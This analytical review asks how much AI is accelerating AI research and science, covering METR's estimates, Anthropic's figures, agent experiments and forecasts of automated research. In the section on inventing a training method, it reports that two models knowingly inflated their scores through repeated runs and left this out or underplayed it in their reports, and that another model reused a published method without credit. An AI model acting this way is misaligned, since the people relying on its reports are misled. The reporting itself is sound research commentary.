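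Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
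| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, so its help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

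Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR arrived at its 80% figure. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Progress was faster, but AI was not running the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers had seen "signs of life". In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have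 crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) is a pilot experiment on the benefit of better models. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

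### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the figure in the press. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish the share of their AI research and development that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

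A share of 26% cannot by itself explain a doubling of pace. Suppose the shares measure working time, Claude finishes its part instantly and nothing else changes. The remaining work still takes 74% of the original time, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI has nearly doubled the pace, it must also be speeding up the work that people lead.

The share also depends on how someone divides research into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published a first list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A simple average of such ratings would give equal weight to choosing a research question and fixing a crashed training run.

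The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a separate Anthropic test of research judgement, which compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But difficult points are not typical of research as a whole, and choosing one good step is easier than planning a project.

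### Inventing a training method

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a method humans had recently published in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The test used two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been exposed to SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

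On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. In Epoch AI's full results, Fable 5's method achieved only 2% of SDPO's gain, and Owen and Bye say it failed to improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Both predicted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the extra runs only in passing and Sol's left them out, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

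A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet neither matched its results. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the team gave it the text of the paper.

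### Two unpublished papers

Many research questions don't come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how language models represent different personas and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built for.

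For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistical problems, such as a bug in the agent software. This surprised the collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues, since nine of the eleven who said what they had expected thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

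The agents did much worse at deciding what to investigate and what the results meant. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could help. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

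Better feedback would probably not have been enough. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they could not test whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because both papers were poor.

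Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review. But the graders of these two papers were experts on the exact questions and confident in their scores, so such low marks are unlikely to be bad luck. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had most of the same problems.

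### Why the results differ

| Measurement | Who did the work | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | staff using AI | benchmark scores | about twice the earlier pace |
| METR's pilot | people using AI | speed of a script | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |
| Anthropic's estimate | Claude, under supervision | share of research it led | 26% |
| Owen and Bye | an agent alone | gain from a new method | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
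| Kirgis and colleagues | an agent alone | grades from experts | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

AI appears to speed up research a great deal at Anthropic, yet agents failed at both kinds of independent project. These results are compatible because people at Anthropic can choose the question, notice a dead end and reject a misleading result, all of which the agents did badly. Claude could lead many smaller pieces of work without being able to carry out a whole project.

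Kirgis and colleagues stress the difference between open questions and tasks with a fixed score. They list several successes on fixed-score tasks, including AlphaEvolve and agents that beat experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. This difference explains their own result well, but not that of Owen and Bye, whose agents had a score to improve.

The number of attempts probably matters as well. AlphaEvolve works best when a computer can test each proposal quickly, but testing a new training method takes a full training run. If each run took 100 processor-hours, 3,000 hours would allow only 30 runs. An agent whose ideas work once in a thousand attempts would almost certainly find nothing, so it would need good judgement about which ideas to try. Noise makes this harder, since one lucky run can look like a discovery.

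The findings on honesty conflict more directly. Owen and Bye found that both models inflated their scores, while Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence did not support. The task may again be responsible, because repeated runs can raise a numerical score but do little to impress a reviewer looking for weak arguments. The main experiments also used different models, so the cause is uncertain.

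Some of the failures may be out of date, since companies have released stronger models than those tested. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing published research results, and had almost mastered it fifteen months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

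Newer models still fall short in some areas. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard expected of an employee. Work that meets 65% of the criteria can still save a colleague time, but someone has to find and fix its faults.

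### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

Scientists in other fields also report that AI saves time. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means doing the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists may have misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, and Google sells AI tools.

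About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI, it produces 15 and tests 12. It tests 20% more than before, but its backlog grows by three a month. An AI that suggested even more hypotheses would then help only if they were better than those already waiting.

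How much AI can speed up testing depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. In fluid mechanics the test is often a simulation, so a faster solver or a reliable surrogate would speed up testing. But a surrogate that fails on unfamiliar flows would be a poor test of a new idea, because new ideas often involve conditions missing from its training data.

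## Forecasts of automated science

The best-known forecasts of automated science assume that AI will do a researcher's work, such as choosing questions, writing programs and running experiments. None depends on predicting chaotic systems further ahead, and one of the boldest explicitly rules that out.

### Amodei's five limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has an interest in high expectations for AI. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, can operate laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

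He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. Today's systems fit part of the description, since they have proved famous conjectures, but agents did poorly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research projects. The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Amodei rejects the idea that it would then transform the world in days, because even a very intelligent system would face five limits:

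- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some things are intrinsically complex, including chaotic systems.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
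- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei writes that even incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies attracting each other by gravity, "only marginally further ahead" than today's people and computers. He explains in a footnote that errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly, and measurement error may reduce the gain further.

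His conclusion is right, but measurement error is usually the main limit rather than an additional one. Suppose astronomers know the starting positions to one part in a billion and can tolerate an error of one part in ten. The perfect-model formula then gives a forecast horizon of ln(10⁸), or about 18 Lyapunov times. An ordinary computer with 64-bit numbers can follow the Lorenz equations for about 32 Lyapunov times. On a similar system, it could already compute further ahead than the measurements allow, so a bigger computer would not extend the forecast.

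Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around some of the five limits, for example by inventing a better instrument or replacing an animal experiment with one on cells. He also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will matter less for science than many people imagine because of the same limits.

### Dates for automated AI research

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without people. He gives a 30% chance for 2027.

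Clark argues that AI research advances mostly through unglamorous engineering. Researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and someone only occasionally has an idea as important as the transformer. AI has become very good at this kind of engineering. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up a small training program. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Models did less well at improving small language models after pretraining. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts had trained.

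Clark kept the 2027 figure at 30% because AI had not yet shown major creative insight. His evidence from mathematics was modest at the time. A team had run a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. AI has since solved problems as famous as the Unique Games Conjecture, which weakens Clark's reason, although a proof is much easier to check than a new training method.

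In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expect automation sooner. In November, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

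Their biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4% chance. They made new forecasts by several methods, including these:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
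|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, the model may be wrong about how AI progress works, and keeping only the runs that match what happened does not correct any such error. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no strong conclusion. The date also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

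The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often, and by enough within a year to suggest that its dates are less precise than they look. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they added new methods because nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace human programmers. By November, they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as they had projected in the scenario for five months later.

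### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument from AI research to technology in general. In its calculation, AI models become about 10 times as efficient to run each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. The number of AI systems doing research at a given level of ability could therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

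Suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit in some year. If the AI contribution then grows 25-fold and the human contribution grows 4%, the total a year later is about 26 units, thirteen times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that growth on this scale would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Increasing research effort thirteenfold might not increase progress thirteenfold, because many of the new researchers could be waiting for the same experiment. According to Forethought's paper, progress would be uneven, with the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. This forecast depends partly on how reliable surrogates are, because a fast but misleading simulation would produce less progress than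 predicted.

### Doubts that do not depend on chaos

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main sceptical case, which they base on people and institutions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that this framework holds unless there is a sudden break, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

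Responding to Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan argues that automating tasks is different from making faster progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task. People would keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks and would continue to limit the pace of progress.

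He also thinks scientists may produce more without science advancing faster. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this the production-progress paradox. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study that fits the idea. Scientists who used AI wrote more papers, were cited more and were promoted sooner, but their research covered a narrower range of questions. These are correlations, so AI may not have caused the narrowing.

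METR's findings at Anthropic partly address Narayanan's objection, because the models not only contained more code but also improved faster. But METR measured the improvement mainly with benchmark scores, and better scores may not mean equal progress on open research questions.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI research would enter runaway acceleration even if AI did all of it. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain then leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, and all the further gains together add at most a quarter of the original gain. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR reported an acceleration some weeks later. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

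### An argument from surrogate limits

Some scientists doubt forecasts of automated science for a different reason, which DeWitt describes: they have seen how badly neural networks predict complicated systems. Their argument has three premises:

1. Surrogates cannot forecast far into chaos.
2. Much of science needs such forecasts.
3. Automated science would work through surrogates.

They conclude that automated science will be slow.

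The claim that learned surrogates cannot forecast chaotic systems far ahead is mostly true. After nine years of work on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the best forecasts on a large domain last about nine Lyapunov times. The strongest argument for the claim is that measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times, whatever the method, and this will remain true for a superintelligence. But many surrogates fail much earlier than chaos requires, and better methods can recover the lost forecast time. A short horizon can also be long enough to be useful, since two to four Lyapunov times of weather are more than a week.

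The claim that much of science needs long forecasts is harder to defend, though some important questions do need them, such as whether a storm will hit a particular city next month. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers a broader argument, that limited observations and growing errors restrict predictions of human societies as well as weather. If so, even a superhuman intelligence might have only a limited advantage over people, but the paper leaves this open.

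Most research aims for something other than a long forecast, such as a proof, a design, a long-run average or a way to control a system. Even testing an equation for a chaotic system takes only short forecasts, each lasting no more than a fraction of a Lyapunov time. Suppose each forecast has a random error of 1%, and a missing term in the equation shifts every forecast by 0.05% in the same direction. One test would not reveal the shift, but the average of 10,000 independent tests has a standard error of 0.01%, so the shift would be clearly detectable.

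Intelligence can still be useful when the ceiling on prediction is low. AI Impacts notes that reaching the ceiling may take no less skill in a chaotic system, because good rules of thumb can be hard to find. In pinball, for example, professionals do far better than beginners. Gwern similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the steeply rising amounts of computation some problems require do not show that AI will be weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can have a disproportionately large effect.

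The weakest claim is that automated science would work through surrogates. It has some support, since many scientists have met AI mainly as a prediction tool, and fast simulations will often be useful to research agents. These agents could also repeat earlier researchers' mistakes. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, counts about 650 papers in 30 fields with leakage, an error that gives a model improper access to the answers to its test. It also observes that researchers who expect too much keep adjusting a model that predicts poorly, when they may have reached an inherent limit to prediction. An agent with a large budget could waste a lot of computing power this way.

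But the forecasters describe a different kind of AI. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new methods. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means a tool for analysing data. Clark's evidence is about writing code and improving training programs. Such a system would have many tools besides a surrogate, and could write a conventional solver if the surrogate worked poorly.

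Even if all three premises were true, they would limit how far ahead AI can predict, not how quickly it makes discoveries. As an invented example, suppose weather forecasts are now useful up to ten days ahead, chaos limits them to sixteen, and human researchers add one day per decade. They would reach the limit in 60 years, and researchers ten times as fast would reach it in six. In drug research, there is no known ceiling on how good medicines can become, but the time each trial takes limits the speed of discovery.

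### What a faster simulation adds

The effect of speeding up one part of a project follows from a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Clark expects the same problem across the economy, with slow steps such as drug trials holding up faster ones.

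Suppose simulation takes 40% of a project's time, and people spend the other 60% planning, writing code and interpreting results. A surrogate could make the simulation 100 times faster, and agents could do the rest ten times faster. None of these numbers comes from a real project.

| Change | Time left, % of original | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Agents only | 46 | 2.2 |
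| Both | 6.4 | 16 |
| Both, with a conventional solver repeating a tenth of the runs | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Even an instant surrogate could not raise the first speedup above 1.7, because the work done by people would still take 60% of the original time. The two changes together achieve far more than the product of their separate speedups, about 3.6, because each removes the delay that limits the other's effect.

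The quality of surrogates therefore matters more once agents do the rest of the work. If the surrogate is only 10 times faster than a good solver, the overall speed-up falls from 1.7 to 1.6 in a project run by people, but from 16 to 10 in one run by agents. This is a realistic concern, since many published speed-ups would shrink in a fair comparison. An unreliable surrogate also slows the project because someone has to check it (last row).

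Physical experiments can limit the speedup much more. Suppose simulation still takes 40% of the project's time, but people's work takes 40% and an experiment that can't be sped up takes the other 20%. With the same surrogate and agents, the project finishes only 4.1 times as fast. Even with better surrogates and agents, the speedup could not exceed a factor of 5.

### Where each field slows down

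Mathematics has the fewest delays because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal one. Agents that work ten times as fast could therefore produce proofs nearly ten times as fast. Mathematicians sometimes get ideas for what to prove from simulations, but they can discard the bad ones. Choosing worthwhile problems and understanding the answers is slower than producing the proofs.

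AI research has to wait for computers, because a new training method must be tested in training runs, and a large run takes time however quickly someone had the idea. Lifland and colleagues stress that accelerating overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the formula, for example, if training runs took 40% of the time and did not get faster, everything else would have to go about 3.2 times as fast to make the whole process 1.7 times as fast. Researchers can reduce the delay by using small runs in place of large ones, but some methods that work in small runs fail in large ones.

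Errors could also build up if each AI trains the next, somewhat as they do in a rollout. In Clark's example, a method for keeping AI's behaviour in line with human intentions is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors. People or other AI systems could test each generation before it trains the next, but any faults the tests miss would still carry over.

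Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster progress in AI models from their effect on the rest of the world, which depends on adoption and other bottlenecks. Climate science has such a bottleneck because there is only one Earth to observe. Simulation uses much of the field's computing power, so emulators help a great deal with familiar conditions. For a much warmer world, emulators need training data from physics-based models. AI agents could help write those models and speed them up, but nobody can compare a projection for 2060 with the actual climate until then. Tests on past decades help, though the past contains no example of such warming.

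In fusion, the slow step is building and running machines. Chaos is not the main obstacle, because a controller can keep correcting the plasma and so needs only short forecasts. Suppose a new reactor takes two years to design and eight to build. If surrogates and agents made the design work 16 times faster, the project would take a little over eight years instead of ten, a speedup of only 1.2 times. AI could help more by finding a design that is quicker to build, or by getting more information from each discharge on an existing machine.

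Biology has the longest physical delays, and Amodei's forecast depends most on overcoming them. If human trials take six years of a ten-year project and AI makes everything else instant, the project is only about 1.7 times as fast. For it to be ten times as fast, the steps that AI doesn't speed up could take no more than one of the original ten years.

Amodei responds partly that many projects can run at once. Ten times as many projects would produce ten times as many results, but each project would still take as long, and they would need far more laboratories and patients in total. He also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

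His hopes for better drugs rest on new techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of this kind, accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a shortage of ideas sometimes slows biology, though a few famous successes do not show how often. Blekhman is more sceptical in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, and expects biology to repeat an older pattern in which a new technology failed to raise productivity as its champions had predicted.

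Complexity also slows biology, but mainly because the body's thousands of interacting processes make it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, rather than because errors grow exponentially. A technique that measures or changes a single process can remove much of that difficulty at once, whereas better measurements extend a chaotic forecast only slightly. Amodei is still very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of biological progress in a single year, because some experiments must be done in sequence however intelligent the researcher is.
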